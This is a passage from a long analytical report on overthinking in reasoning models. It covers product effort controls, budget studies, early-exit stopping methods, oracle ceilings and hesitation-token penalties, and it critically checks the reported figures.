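| AIME 2024 | 100% | 28.0% → 27.3% | 18,063 → 7,099 |

The model used long reasoning more often on harder tests. On MATH500, it was almost 6 points more accurate than a system that used long reasoning on a random 48% of questions, though some of that advantage may come from the extra training rather than from better choices about when to reason at length. It was 4 points less accurate than the original model, which always reasoned at length.

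All of this training used mathematics problems, and the signs of difficulty it taught may not apply to other questions. The fruit-counting questions surrounded by percentages look like hard probability problems, so a model that has learned to think at length about probability might do the same with them, which would do the most harm. Caldarella and colleagues found that a vision model trained to choose between fast and slow reasoning wrote about 5 further utterances after first reaching a right answer, compared with 18 for the most wasteful model. Shorter chains didn't guarantee stable reasoning, however, because models that produced them could still abandon a correct answer.

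### The controls in current products

Commercial developers offer both firm limits on thinking and looser settings, and often revise them. The descriptions here follow their documentation as of 22 and 23 November 2026.

OpenAI's main control over thinking is a setting called reasoning effort. Its levels run from none to max, and each model supports only some of them. The level guides how much the model thinks, but at any given level the model still uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones. A separate parameter, max_output_tokens, caps everything the model generates, including its hidden reasoning. If the model reaches the cap while thinking, it returns no visible answer, and the customer still pays for the tokens. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first.

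Anthropic's *Effort* lists five effort levels, from low to max, and describes the setting as a "behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting affects visible text and tool use as well as thinking. A separate parameter, max_tokens, sets a hard limit on thinking and the reply combined. On models with adaptive thinking, the effort level also influences whether the model thinks at all. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude almost always thinks at high effort, may skip thinking for simple queries at medium, and skips it for simple tasks at low.

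| Control | What it covers | Hard cap or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reasoning effort | Thinking | Guidance |
| OpenAI, max_output_tokens | Thinking and visible output | Hard cap |
| Anthropic, effort | Thinking, visible text and tool use | Guidance |
| Anthropic, max_tokens | Thinking and visible text | Hard cap |
| NVIDIA Nemotron Nano, thinking budget | Thinking only | Hard cap, followed by a forced answer |

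The NVIDIA method in the last row works like Elastic Reasoning during use. *Star Elastic* (2026) explains that the system stops the thinking at the limit and makes the model answer from reasoning that may be incomplete. Google's Gemini 3 Flash has a built-in setting with low and high levels, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models can run with thinking switched on or off.

Some of the newest models give users less direct control over thinking than older ones did. Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 reject any request that sets a thinking budget in tokens or disables thinking. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects an effort level of none. In Gema and colleagues' example, Claude Opus 4 made its best prediction of a student's grade without extended reasoning. Users of the newer models can lower the effort, which may reduce thinking, but they can't turn it off.

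The developers describe in general terms how each effort level affects quality. OpenAI associates higher effort with higher quality. It lists medium for tasks involving judgement and high for hard reasoning, and recommends xhigh only when a customer's own tests show a benefit that justifies the delay and cost. Anthropic writes that Fable 5.2 reaches most of its capability at high effort, that gains beyond that are uneven, and that max often adds little. At low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check during long tasks.

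This advice is mainly about the time and money wasted by too much effort, and less about the possibility that high effort makes an answer worse. Bae and colleagues found that it did when Gemini 3 Flash classified images with distractors. Both developers tell customers to compare effort levels on their own tasks. Anthropic also tells them to repeat the comparison for a new model, because the levels on Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, don't produce the same amount of thinking as those on Sonnet 5.

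### When a larger budget loses answers

Two studies from 2026 try to measure how often extra budget costs a model answers that it already had. Both have serious problems.

Zhou and colleagues made two 32-billion-parameter models think for set lengths between 500 and 16,000 tokens, appending "Wait" when a model stopped early and cutting it off at the limit. On 60 AIME problems, the DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 37.8% at 2,000 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell slightly to 54.9% at 16,000. On GPQA, it peaked at 55.6% at 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% at 16,000. The researchers also report that beyond about 7,000 tokens on AIME, the model abandoned more right answers than it found.

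The counts behind that last claim don't fit the accuracy figures. From 8,000 tokens onwards, Zhou and colleagues count 43 answers that changed from wrong to right and 61 that changed from right to wrong. A net loss of 18 correct answers on 60 problems would lower accuracy by 30 percentage points, but they report a rise of 1.1 points between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The accuracy figures are also strange because the model gave one deterministic answer to each problem at each budget, so 55.8% would mean that it solved 33.5 of the 60 problems. The decline after 12,000 tokens is about half a problem.

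The rise and fall in accuracy resembles what Ghosal and colleagues found with a similar method, but these figures add little to that evidence. The same caution applies to their estimate that the best budget on MATH500 ranges from 1,000 tokens for the easiest level to 7,500 for the hardest.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four models on 2,017 mathematics and science questions under seven caps, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. After the researchers excluded responses that the cap had cut off, models still answered 3% to 19% of questions correctly under one cap and wrongly under a larger one, depending on the model and the test. They call this genuine overthinking. For 86% to 94% of the affected questions, it occurred in only one of the four models.

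If that result is sound, a fixed setting can't be based on the question alone. A user who finds that 1,000 tokens is best for one kind of question on one model would have to test again on the next model, and nobody could list the questions that call for a low setting on every model.

But the experiment probably didn't measure overthinking. The cap only determines where the server cuts off the text, and nothing in the described setup tells the model what the cap is. The researchers also had the models choose the most probable token at every step, so a response that ends by itself after 800 tokens should be identical under caps of 1,024 and 2,048. If the answer changes anyway, the likely cause is small numerical variation in the computers that run the model rather than the larger cap.

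Chance would also produce the low overlap between models. If each of four models independently loses its answer on a random 5% of questions, 92% of the affected questions will be affected in only one model. At a rate of 10%, the figure is 85%. The reported range of 86% to 94% is close to what independent random errors would give.

The study does show that a hard cap can change which model scores best. On GSM8K, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B led with a cap of 256 tokens, at 62.4%, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 48.6%. With a cap of 4,096, gpt-oss-20b led with 94.9%. Much of this depends on which models finish within the cap. Qwen3-32B, which writes long chains of thought, did not finish on 60% of GPQA questions even at the largest cap. On MATH500 at that cap, gpt-oss-20b had the highest score overall, but Qwen3-32B had the highest score on the questions that all four models finished. A low cap on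 total output can therefore cut off a reasoning model before it gives a good answer, so a test under that cap is a poor measure of the quality of its reasoning.

### Telling a model to be brief

Users can also ask for brevity in the prompt. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 questions from five standard tests and found 115 questions on which small models did better than large ones. He then retested three small and four large models on those questions, telling them to answer in under 50 words for mathematics or 10 words for reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose by 26.3 percentage points, from about 40% to 66%, while the small models' accuracy fell by 3.1 points. The large models overtook the small ones on the mathematics and science questions.

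These were ordinary instruction-following models, and the prompts did not ask for a chain of thought. The large models' median response was 197 tokens, and asking for brevity reduced it to 78. Reasoning models commonly write thousands of tokens before answering, so the experiment is weak evidence of what happens when one of them shortens a long chain of thought.

The choice of questions probably inflates the gain as well. Hakim selected the questions because large models had got them wrong. The models always chose the most probable token, so the same prompt would produce the same wrong answers, and almost any change of wording could correct some of them. To separate the effect of brevity from that of a new prompt, the experiment would need a prompt reworded without asking for shorter answers, and questions chosen without regard to how the large models did.

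Brevity didn't help on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The gap between small and large models grew slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim argues that the extra words help here because the model has to combine information from several sentences. Of the five tests, this one is the most like a judgment task, because the model has to decide what a passage supports.

### Easy questions and hard ones

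Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, built a test that penalises both too much thinking and too little. One half has 1,460 easy questions, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre rod is. A correct answer scores 1 if the model did no thinking, and loses a thousandth of a point for every thinking token, down to 0. The other half contains puzzles and competition mathematics, scored on accuracy alone. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores on the two halves, so a model has to do well on both to score highly.

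| Model | Accuracy, easy | Thinking tokens, easy | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 95.9% | 0 | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 98.1% | 1,588 | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-8B with L1 | 97.5% | 867 | 34.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off | 97.4% | 0 | 32.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | 99.3% | 706 | 58.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 97.5% | 235 | 65.0% |

Aggarwal and colleagues tested 33 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and o3 had the best overall score, at 71.1 out of 100. Most of the thinking models averaged more than 1,300 thinking tokens per easy question. This was largely verbose overthinking. For Qwen3-8B and Sonnet 4, accuracy on the easy questions was about two points higher with thinking on, so the extra tokens did little harm. However, the paper also gives examples in which a model found the right answer and then switched to a wrong one.

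Training for shorter reasoning often reduced overthinking on easy questions but caused underthinking on hard ones. Accuracy on hard questions fell in five of the six combinations of model and method tested. L1 cut Qwen3-8B's thinking on easy questions by 45%, but it also cut thinking on hard questions from nearly 14,000 tokens to about 4,900 and lowered accuracy on them by 13.1 points. Aggarwal and Welleck developed L1 and also helped create this benchmark, so the unfavourable result doesn't come from a competitor.

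The exception was AdaptThink, which also adds a length term to the reward. It cut one model's thinking on easy questions by 82% while lowering accuracy by 0.7 points, and it raised accuracy on hard questions by 1.8 points. On non-mathematical questions, however, it cut thinking by only 37%. A simple instruction not to overthink did reasonably well by comparison. Averaged over several Qwen3 models, it cut thinking on the easy questions by 23% with no loss of accuracy, but lowered accuracy on the hard ones by 1.1 points.

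A separate model, called a router, can also decide whether to turn thinking on. The Qwen3 models' average score was 46.9 with a router that classified each question as simple or complex, compared with about 24 with thinking always on or always off. With perfect routing, which would turn thinking off for every easy question and on for every hard one, they would have scored 61.2.

How much a model thinks seems to depend partly on how difficult a question looks. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question increased thinking by about 42 tokens. Models also thought much longer about questions with numerical answers, even when the answer was a simple fact. Gema and colleagues' counting questions combine both features, since they contain irrelevant material and many numbers.

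Judgment tasks don't fit well into this division between easy and hard questions. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrote the general questions in the easy half along with their answers, and a question stayed in only if the same model then gave that answer eight times out of eight. This excludes most questions on which reasonable answers differ. A type of reasoning puzzle entered the hard half only if a small thinking model beat a much larger model without thinking by more than 10 percentage points. So in this benchmark, the best policy is to think more when a question is harder. Predicting a student's grade from a few habits is also hard, but larger budgets made several models worse at it, so giving harder questions more thinking could lower accuracy there even if difficulty were judged perfectly.

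### Who has to know the right budget?

To set a token budget, the user has to know how much thinking will help. An effort level requires only a rough choice from the user, and the model allocates the tokens. With adaptive thinking, the model decides how much to think about each question, based on signs of difficulty it learned in training. Developers choose default settings by guessing what the average customer needs.

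In mathematics and programming, more thinking usually helps up to a point, so users can raise the setting until the gains no longer justify the cost, and they can often check the answers. On judgment tasks, more thinking doesn't help as reliably, and the answers are harder to check. On grade prediction, a larger budget hurt some of the models Gema and colleagues tested and helped another, so whether to turn the setting up or down depends on the model as well as the task.

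A user with past cases and known outcomes can test which effort setting works best. A school could run several hundred old student records at each setting and compare the predictions with the real grades. The sample has to be fairly large. If two settings are each right about 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference between them is almost 6 percentage points with 100 cases and about 2 points with 1,000. The setting that does best on average may still be wrong for many individual cases. The school might gain more by putting some of the old records into the prompt, as Gema and colleagues did with their example students.

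A lawyer choosing between two contract summaries usually has no such records. To create them, someone would have to decide which summary was better in a few hundred earlier pairs, and other experts might disagree with those labels. Without the records, the lawyer can still ask the model to compare the summaries at low effort and again at high effort. If the answers differ, the judgment is unstable and a person should check the termination date. If they agree, that is mildly reassuring, but the model may have picked the same summary both times only because it reads more smoothly.

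## Does stopping a model early protect its correct answers?

Users must set a token budget or an effort level before the model starts, when nobody knows how much thinking the question needs. Early exit instead stops the reasoning when some signal during it suggests that the answer is ready. People who run a model themselves can add the methods described here without retraining it.

Stopping a model early could save the tokens that verbose overthinking wastes and preserve a correct answer before harmful overthinking replaces it. There is good evidence that early stopping saves tokens, but much weaker evidence that it protects correct answers. One reason is that most of the signals used to decide when to stop detect whether a model has settled on an answer, and a model can settle on a wrong one.

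### Four stopping signals

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, look for agreement between provisional answers. Every 64 tokens or so, their program interrupts the chain of thought with the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of a final answer. The model fills in the answer. The program records it, deletes the interruption and lets the reasoning continue. After each interruption it computes

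agreement = (how many of the last w answers equal the newest one) / w

and stops the model when agreement reaches a threshold. Answers that contain words such as "wait" or "hmm" don't count.

The window w, the number of equal answers in a row required to stop the model, can decide whether its final answer is correct. Suppose the right answer is 15 and successive interruptions produce 12, 15, 15 and 18. A rule that requires two equal answers stops at 15, while a rule that requires three lets the model go on to 18. If the answers are 12, 12, 15, 15 and 15 instead, the two-answer rule stops at 12 and the three-answer rule stops at 15.

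On three sets of competition mathematics problems, the method cut token use by 11% to 29% with no loss of accuracy. Fu and colleagues also prove that, if a model's answers eventually stop changing, a long enough run of equal answers will be close to the answer that the full chain would have reached. A rule that always predicted the model's final answer would save tokens without changing accuracy, because it would also reproduce the model's wrong answers. Because the proof assumes that the answers eventually stop changing, it does not cover a model that gives the right answer for a long time and then changes it.

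Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, use a signal that doesn't require a provisional answer. After each paragraph, their program temporarily adds the marker that ends the thinking and looks at the probabilities the model gives to the very next token. It computes their entropy,

H = −Σ p log p

which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and larger when the probabilities are spread out. Entropy usually starts high, falls, and levels off at about the point where accuracy stops improving. To detect the levelling off, the program keeps a running mean M and a running variance V:

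M ← 0.8 × M + 0.2 × H

V ← 0.8 × V + 0.2 × (H − M)²

The method stops the model when V, corrected for starting at zero, falls below a threshold. Each check takes about as much compute as generating one token. A small model can also compute the entropy from a larger model's text, so the method works even when a company hides its model's probabilities. Wang and colleagues monitored Claude 3.7 Sonnet this way with a 4-billion-parameter model. On MATH500 and AIME 2025, the method saved 12% to 22% of tokens without harming accuracy.

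The variance rule tests whether entropy is steady, not whether it is low. If a model stayed evenly split between two answers, H would stay at about 0.69, V would shrink, and the program would eventually stop the model while it was still undecided.

ThinkBrake, as Guan, Li and colleagues describe it in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measures the margin between the probabilities of the end-of-thinking marker and the most likely other token at the end of a step. If the other token has a probability of 50% and the marker 20%, the margin is ln(0.5 / 0.2), or about 0.92. With a threshold of 1, ThinkBrake would stop the model there, although the model was more likely to continue.

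### One algorithm, step by step

The fourth signal is the model's confidence in a trial answer. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, call their method DEER. It works as follows:

1. The model reasons normally until it writes "Wait", a word that often marks a change of approach.
2. The program replaces that word with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer.
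3. The program takes the probability of each of the n tokens in the trial answer and computes their geometric mean, confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).
4. If confidence is above 0.95, the program ends the thinking and the model writes up its solution. Otherwise the program deletes the trial answer, and the model continues from the point where it had paused.

In the earlier problem, whose answer is 15, the model's trial answer at the first "Wait" is 12, with a confidence of 0.80, so the model continues. At the second "Wait", the trial answer is 15, with a confidence of 0.97, and the program stops the model before it would have switched to 18. If the model's confidence in 12 had been 0.96, however, the program would have stopped it at the first "Wait", with a wrong answer it was about to correct.

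Early exit can therefore protect right answers only if confidence is a good guide to correctness, as it often is in mathematics. When DEER stopped Qwen3 models early, their answers were right 88% to 98% of the time, depending on the task and the size of the model. But *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that these models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers, and that DEER therefore adds a second condition for them, which is that the model must write the end-of-thinking marker unprompted after the trial answer. When the paper tested the two conditions separately on MATH500, the marker alone gave higher accuracy than confidence alone.

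Averaging over tokens can also hide doubt in longer answers. Suppose the model compares two contract summaries and its trial answer is a ten-token sentence saying that the second is better. Nine of the tokens have probabilities near 100%, and the word "second" has a probability of 60%. The geometric mean is about 0.6^(1/10), or just over 0.95, so DEER would accept the answer. If the answer were a single token with a probability of 60%, the confidence would be 0.60 and the model would keep reasoning.

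### What DEER gained

| Model and test | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, MATH500 | 87.4% → 89.8% | 3,858 → 2,143 |
| DeepSeek 7B, AIME 2024 | 41.7% → 49.2% | 13,765 → 9,839 |
| DeepSeek 7B, GPQA | 23.7% → 31.3% | 10,247 → 5,469 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH500 | 93.8% → 94.0% | 4,508 → 3,074 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 70.0% → 76.7% | 10,859 → 7,619 |
| Qwen3-14B, GPQA | 60.1% → 57.6% | 7,339 → 2,898 |

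The savings are large, and accuracy rose in five of these six cases. Yang and colleagues also found that early exits corrected more answers than they spoiled. Some of this improvement probably has a simpler cause than protection against harmful overthinking. Many of the original responses in the DEER experiment may have run out of tokens before reaching an answer. The DeepSeek model originally scored 23.7% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. When Guan and colleagues allowed the same model up to 32,768 thinking tokens, it scored 51.8% on GPQA and 93.1% on MATH500.

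Two details in the DEER paper support this explanation. First, the accuracy gains were larger under tighter token limits. Second, in the paper's worked example, the model found the right answer in its first step, then tried a second method, got a conflicting result, and kept checking without ever giving a final answer. Making such a model answer sooner is useful, but this model ran out of time rather than committing to a wrong answer.

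Qwen3-14B lost accuracy on GPQA, where DEER shortened its responses the most. The loss was five questions out of 198, so it could be due to chance.

### When early stopping loses answers

Caldarella and colleagues tested directly whether early stopping reduces harmful overthinking. They used models that take images as well as text and treated each line of reasoning as a step. They extracted the model's current answer after each step and stopped the model once that answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. This is a version of Fu and colleagues' agreement rule.

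| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average steps | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Same answer for 5 steps | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| Same answer for 2 steps | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

The five-step rule cut the reasoning by 48% and the two-step rule by 70%, but accuracy fell by two to three points and the rate of harmful overthinking rose.

Stopping a model early can raise the rate of harmful overthinking because the rate doesn't count responses that lose the right answer and later recover it. Suppose a model has the right answer at step 2, switches to a wrong one at step 4, and returns to the right one at step 12. The full response ends correctly, so it doesn't count as harmful overthinking. Under the five-step rule, the wrong answer holds from step 4 to step 8 and the program stops the model there. The shortened response reached the right answer but ended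 with a wrong one, so it counts as harmful, although the program only removed text. Caldarella and colleagues likewise suggest that aggressive stopping may cut off useful recoveries.

Lost recoveries can't account for the whole rise in the harmful rate, however. Every response that is right at some point either ends right or counts as harmful overthinking, so accuracy and the harmful rate add up to the share of responses that were ever right. That sum is 76.6% without stopping and 82.7% with the five-step rule. Cutting a response short can't add a right answer to it, so if the rule had cut the same responses, the harmful rate could have been at most 12.3% (76.6% minus the rule's 64.3% accuracy). That would be a rise of about 2 points, but the paper reports 8. The sum for the two-step rule, 77.3%, is also slightly too high. Calculating the harmful rate only over responses that were right at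 some point doesn't remove the discrepancy.

The paper doesn't explain it. Caldarella and colleagues may have generated new responses for each rule or extracted the answers differently. The size of the reported increase is unreliable, but the results are still good evidence that this rule reduced accuracy, and they show no sign that it prevented harmful overthinking.

Fu and colleagues lost no accuracy with a similar rule but saved at most 29% of tokens. Here the five-step rule removed almost half of the reasoning, and five steps could be as little as five lines. A stricter rule might have kept more of the recoveries but used more tokens.

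The paper also compares VL-Rethinker, which was trained to think at length, with DualMind-VLM, which learned to choose between fast and slow reasoning. The two were almost equally accurate (66.6% and 66.3%), but DualMind-VLM averaged 11.2 steps to VL-Rethinker's 23.4 and had a lower harmful rate (8.6% against 11.1%).

This is weak evidence that adaptive thinking protects correct answers. The two models come from different training programmes, so they differ in data and rewards as well as in when they think, and any of these differences could have changed the rate at which they lost correct answers. DualMind-VLM also wrote less than half as many steps as VL-Rethinker but lost only about a fifth fewer correct answers. If its reasoning had been just as unstable per step, its shorter responses alone might have reduced the losses by at least that much.

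### How much could perfect stopping gain?

The early-exit methods tested so far might have poor signals for when to stop. To find out how much a better signal could help, researchers use oracle stopping, which uses the correct answer to choose the stopping point. Caldarella and colleagues stop each response at the first step from which the model gives the right answer. On GPQA, this would raise Qwen3's accuracy by about 22 percentage points, to 77.9%. On AIME 2025, where the model ordinarily scored 58.3%, it would reach 91.7%.

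Guan and colleagues took a more detailed measurement, in which six models each wrote 16 chains of thought for each of 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. The researchers divided every chain into steps of about 256 tokens, cut it at each boundary, and had the model answer 16 times from the text before the cut. Accuracy at a cut is the share of those answers that were right, and the chain's peak is the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after the peak, and accuracy was 9.03 percentage points lower at the end of the chain than at the peak.

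| Test | Thinking tokens after the peak | Accuracy lost after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.8% | 1.83 points |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 57.2% | 4.88 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 59.9% | 12.42 points |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 16.98 points |

Models wasted the most tokens on MATH500 but were least likely to abandon a right answer there. Most early-exit papers report results on MATH500, so the large token savings they find are weak evidence that a method can keep a model from abandoning right answers.

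Most of the later steps left accuracy unchanged, but among those that changed it, the share of decreases grew as the chains went on. Accuracy also peaked at different points in different attempts. When the same model answered the same question twice, the two chains differed on average by 20 points in the share of tokens after the peak and by 10 points in the accuracy lost. This is an argument for early exit over a fixed budget, since no single limit would suit both chains.

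Guan and colleagues then calculated the best accuracy that three kinds of oracle could reach. Full thinking scored 72.33% by the same measure.

| Oracle | What it chooses | Highest accuracy | Share of full thinking budget needed to match full thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | No thinking or full thinking for each question | About 73% | 71.4% |
| Fixed budget | One token limit for each question | About 76% | 35.0% |
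| Early exit | A stopping point for each chain | About 81% | 14.2% |

Even a system that always turned thinking off at the right time would gain less than a point of accuracy on these tests, so the benefit of routing here is almost entirely in saved computation.

They also built a benchmark, OTBench, from these measurements and used it to test one published method of each kind: ThinkSwitcher for routing, Predictive Scheduling for budgets and ThinkBrake for early exit. All three fell below their ceilings, as they were bound to, because the oracle picks the best of the same measured options available to the method. The size of the gap could be informative, but one adapted method of each kind is too little evidence to judge a whole strategy.

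### How far to trust the ceilings

An oracle picks the stopping point with the best score, and some good scores are due to luck. If a model guessed at random among four options, ten independent guesses would include the right one 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94% of the time. The model would therefore score 94% if an oracle stopped it at the first right guess.

Answers from neighbouring cuts are far from independent, because they share almost all of their reasoning. On GPQA, Caldarella and colleagues cut Qwen3's chains at about 126 places on average, and on 22% of the questions no cut produced the right answer. 126 independent guesses would almost always have included it.

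But random guessing would produce about the same rate of harm if the model changed its answer two or three times on each question it got wrong. Qwen3 ended with a wrong answer on 44.2% of the questions, and on half of these it had given the right answer at some earlier cut. Two random guesses among four options would include the right one 44% of the time, and three would 58% of the time.

Caldarella and colleagues have two pieces of evidence against this explanation. One is the comparison of answer formats described earlier. Among questions that the models solved at some point, harmful overthinking affected 24% of the free-form ones and 11% of the multiple-choice ones. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which a blind guess would almost never match, so a model that gives the right number partway through has usually made some progress.

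A model can still make an informed guess on a free-form question. If it has narrowed the answer down to four plausible numbers, it is in much the same position as a model choosing among four options. Caldarella and colleagues' method is also sensitive to rare successes, since it counts a problem as solved if the model answers correctly at any cut. A model with an independent 1% chance of writing the right number at each of 100 cuts would do so at least once 63% of the time. Guan and colleagues average 16 answers at each cut, so one lucky answer raises the measured accuracy by only about 6 points. They found much smaller losses on AIME than on GPQA, which is multiple-choice. The two studies used different models and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but these points weaken the argument from free-form answers.

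The other evidence comes from robustness checks, in which Caldarella and colleagues repeated the analysis with three random seeds, two wordings of the phrase that forces an answer, and two models for extracting it. The questions kept nearly the same order when ranked by how soon the right answer first appeared. The checks cover only one model, VL-Rethinker, on one benchmark, but they make it unlikely that the measurements depend on a particular phrase or extractor. They don't rule out the possibility that early correct answers are lucky guesses. If a model guesses right 20% of the time on one question and 2% on another, its first correct guess will usually come earlier on the first question, whatever the seed or wording.

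Sampling 16 answers at each cut reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a question is 50% at every one of 20 cuts, so that further reasoning neither helps nor hurts. With 16 answers per cut, the best of the 20 measured scores will average about 73%, and the chain will appear to lose about 23 points after its peak purely because of noise. A question that the model always gets right has no such noise. This may partly explain why MATH500, where full thinking is about 95% accurate, shows so little loss, while GPQA, where it is 63% accurate, shows so much.

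Guan and colleagues recalculated the loss with fewer answers per cut, which makes it possible to estimate the size of the bias. The loss was 11.07 points with 4 answers, 9.87 with 8, 9.34 with 12 and 9.03 with all 16. These figures fall almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against 1/√n, where n is the number of answers. Extending the line to an unlimited number of answers gives a loss of about 7 points. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that the ceiling for early exit is nearer 79% than 81%. The reported 95% interval for the loss, 8.36 to 9.72 points, doesn't account for this bias because the resampling kept the 16 answers fixed. A cleaner estimate would use eight of the answers to choose the stopping point and the other eight to score it.

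The bias also affects the comparison between strategies. The routing and fixed-budget oracles make one choice for all 16 chains of a question, so they score each option on 256 answers. The early-exit oracle chooses separately for each chain, so it scores each option on only 16 answers. Its lead over the others is therefore probably smaller than it looks.

A real program could not match even a noise-free oracle, because the oracle uses the answer key. Suppose a model alternates between 90% confidence in the right option and 90% confidence in the wrong one. The oracle always stops when the model favors the right option, and scores 90%. A program without the answer key gets the same confidence reading in both cases, so if the model favors each option equally often, the program will be right half the time. Part of the gap between real methods and their oracle ceilings therefore comes from the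 answer key, which no stopping signal can replace.

### Why even perfect stopping would be avoidance

A perfect stopping program would end every chain while the model still had the right answer, giving users more right answers from fewer tokens. It would not change the model, though. If the user turned the program off, or a problem required the model to keep going after its first good answer, the model would lose right answers as often as before.

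Caldarella and colleagues found that after a model first reached the right answer, the probability that it still held that answer dropped steeply as it kept reasoning, levelling off at around 20% after roughly 100 further steps. Only long chains reach that point, and these tend to come from hard questions, so the figure overstates the decline on an ordinary question. Whatever the size of the decline, early exit only stops the model partway through it and doesn't make the model less likely to abandon a correct answer if it continues. Testing whether that tendency has been repaired means measuring accuracy when the model has to reason at length, which early exit prevents.

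A stopping program also needs the right answer to appear before a wrong one becomes stable, which is least certain in judgment tasks. When longer reasoning moved Claude Opus 4's prediction of a student's grade from a nearly correct 7.2 to 5, a program would have had to stop it near the beginning. The agreement and confidence signals might not have favored 7.2, since a model can be confident in a plausible but mistaken argument. The tests of DEER, EAT and Certaindex used mathematics, science, programming and similar tasks, so they don't show how often this would happen in judgment tasks.

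### Penalising hesitation in compressed models

Another method changes what the model writes instead of when it stops. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) studied quantised models, whose weights are stored in fewer bits so that they run on cheaper hardware. Mild compression, to 4-bit weights, barely changed the accuracy of the smallest model tested or the length of its chains of thought, so the 4-bit copy of DeepSeek R1 in Gema and colleagues' experiments may also have been little affected. When a method called AWQ compressed the same small model to 3 bits, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average chain of thought grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens.

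Lotfi and colleagues used a language model to sort the wrong answers by cause. The uncompressed model made 72 errors on the 500 problems, and in 19 of them it had reached the right solution without committing to it. The compressed model made 265 errors, of which 139 were of this kind. Compression changed the model's word choice most at points where the model was already unsure how to continue, and at those points it often produced words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively".

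Lotfi and colleagues apply a penalty during generation rather than through the training reward. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. At every step, they subtracted a fixed amount λ from the scores of 50 tokens that express hesitation or a change of direction. With λ = 1, a 40% chance of writing "Wait" falls to about 20%, while a 95% chance falls only to 87%. The penalty therefore mostly affects choices between tokens with similar probabilities, and the model can still change course when the probability of doing so is high.

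For the small 3-bit model, the penalty reduced the number of correct solutions the model abandoned from 139 to 58 and total errors from 265 to 194. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 61.2%, and the average chain shrank to 12,900 tokens. Counting both correct answers and abandoned solutions, the model solved 374 problems at some point before the penalty and 364 after, so the penalty did not help it find more solutions. But the model kept 84% of the solutions it found, up from 63%.

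That could be partial repair, since the model lost a smaller share of the right answers it reached. It could also be avoidance, because the chains were only about half as long and gave the model fewer chances to go wrong. Some of the abandoned solutions may also come from responses that never reached a final answer, which shorter reasoning would fix by itself. Separating these explanations would require comparing the model with and without the penalty at the same length, which the paper doesn't do.

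The controls do show that it matters which tokens are penalised. Penalising 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Penalising the tokens that compression changed least, mostly mathematical symbols and formatting, made reasoning chains up to 41% longer and lowered accuracy. When Lotfi and colleagues raised the scores of the hesitation tokens instead of penalising them, chains grew by up to 445% and accuracy fell by up to 34%.

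Uncompressed models benefited too, but less. Their chains became 6% to 10% shorter, and average accuracy over five tests rose by 0.8 to 3.4 points. These results use the λ that worked best for each model on the test questions themselves, so they are somewhat optimistic.

All five tests cover mathematics, programming or science, and the list of penalized words may not suit judgment tasks. It includes "but" and "however", which often introduce the deciding fact. For example, a model comparing two contract summaries might write that the second is clumsy but gives the correct termination date. If the penalty makes the model less likely to add the clause about the date, it may choose the smoother summary.

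## Do models that grade answers judge better with less thinking?

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another. The grading model, called a judge, picks the better of two responses or gives a single response a score or a verdict such as "correct". Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by how often it agrees with reference labels, which come from human graders, an answer key or another model.

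Grading answers is the most direct test of judgment available. A model comparing two contract summaries only has to decide which differences matter, without writing anything good itself, and each decision can be scored against a label.

Accuracy is a less meaningful measure of a judge when the labels are opinions. Suppose 60% of experts prefer the smoother summary and 40% prefer the one with the right termination date. Two experts picked at random would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and no judge could agree with a random expert more than 60% of the time. If longer reasoning led a judge to notice the wrong date that most experts had overlooked, the judge's measured accuracy would fall.

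Most studies of judges compare a model with thinking on and off. To detect overthinking, they would also need to compare long thinking with moderate thinking. If a judge were right 60% of the time without thinking, 80% after 2,000 tokens and 75% after 10,000, comparing only no thinking with 10,000 tokens would show a 15-point gain but miss the 5-point drop after 2,000 tokens.

### Turning thinking on

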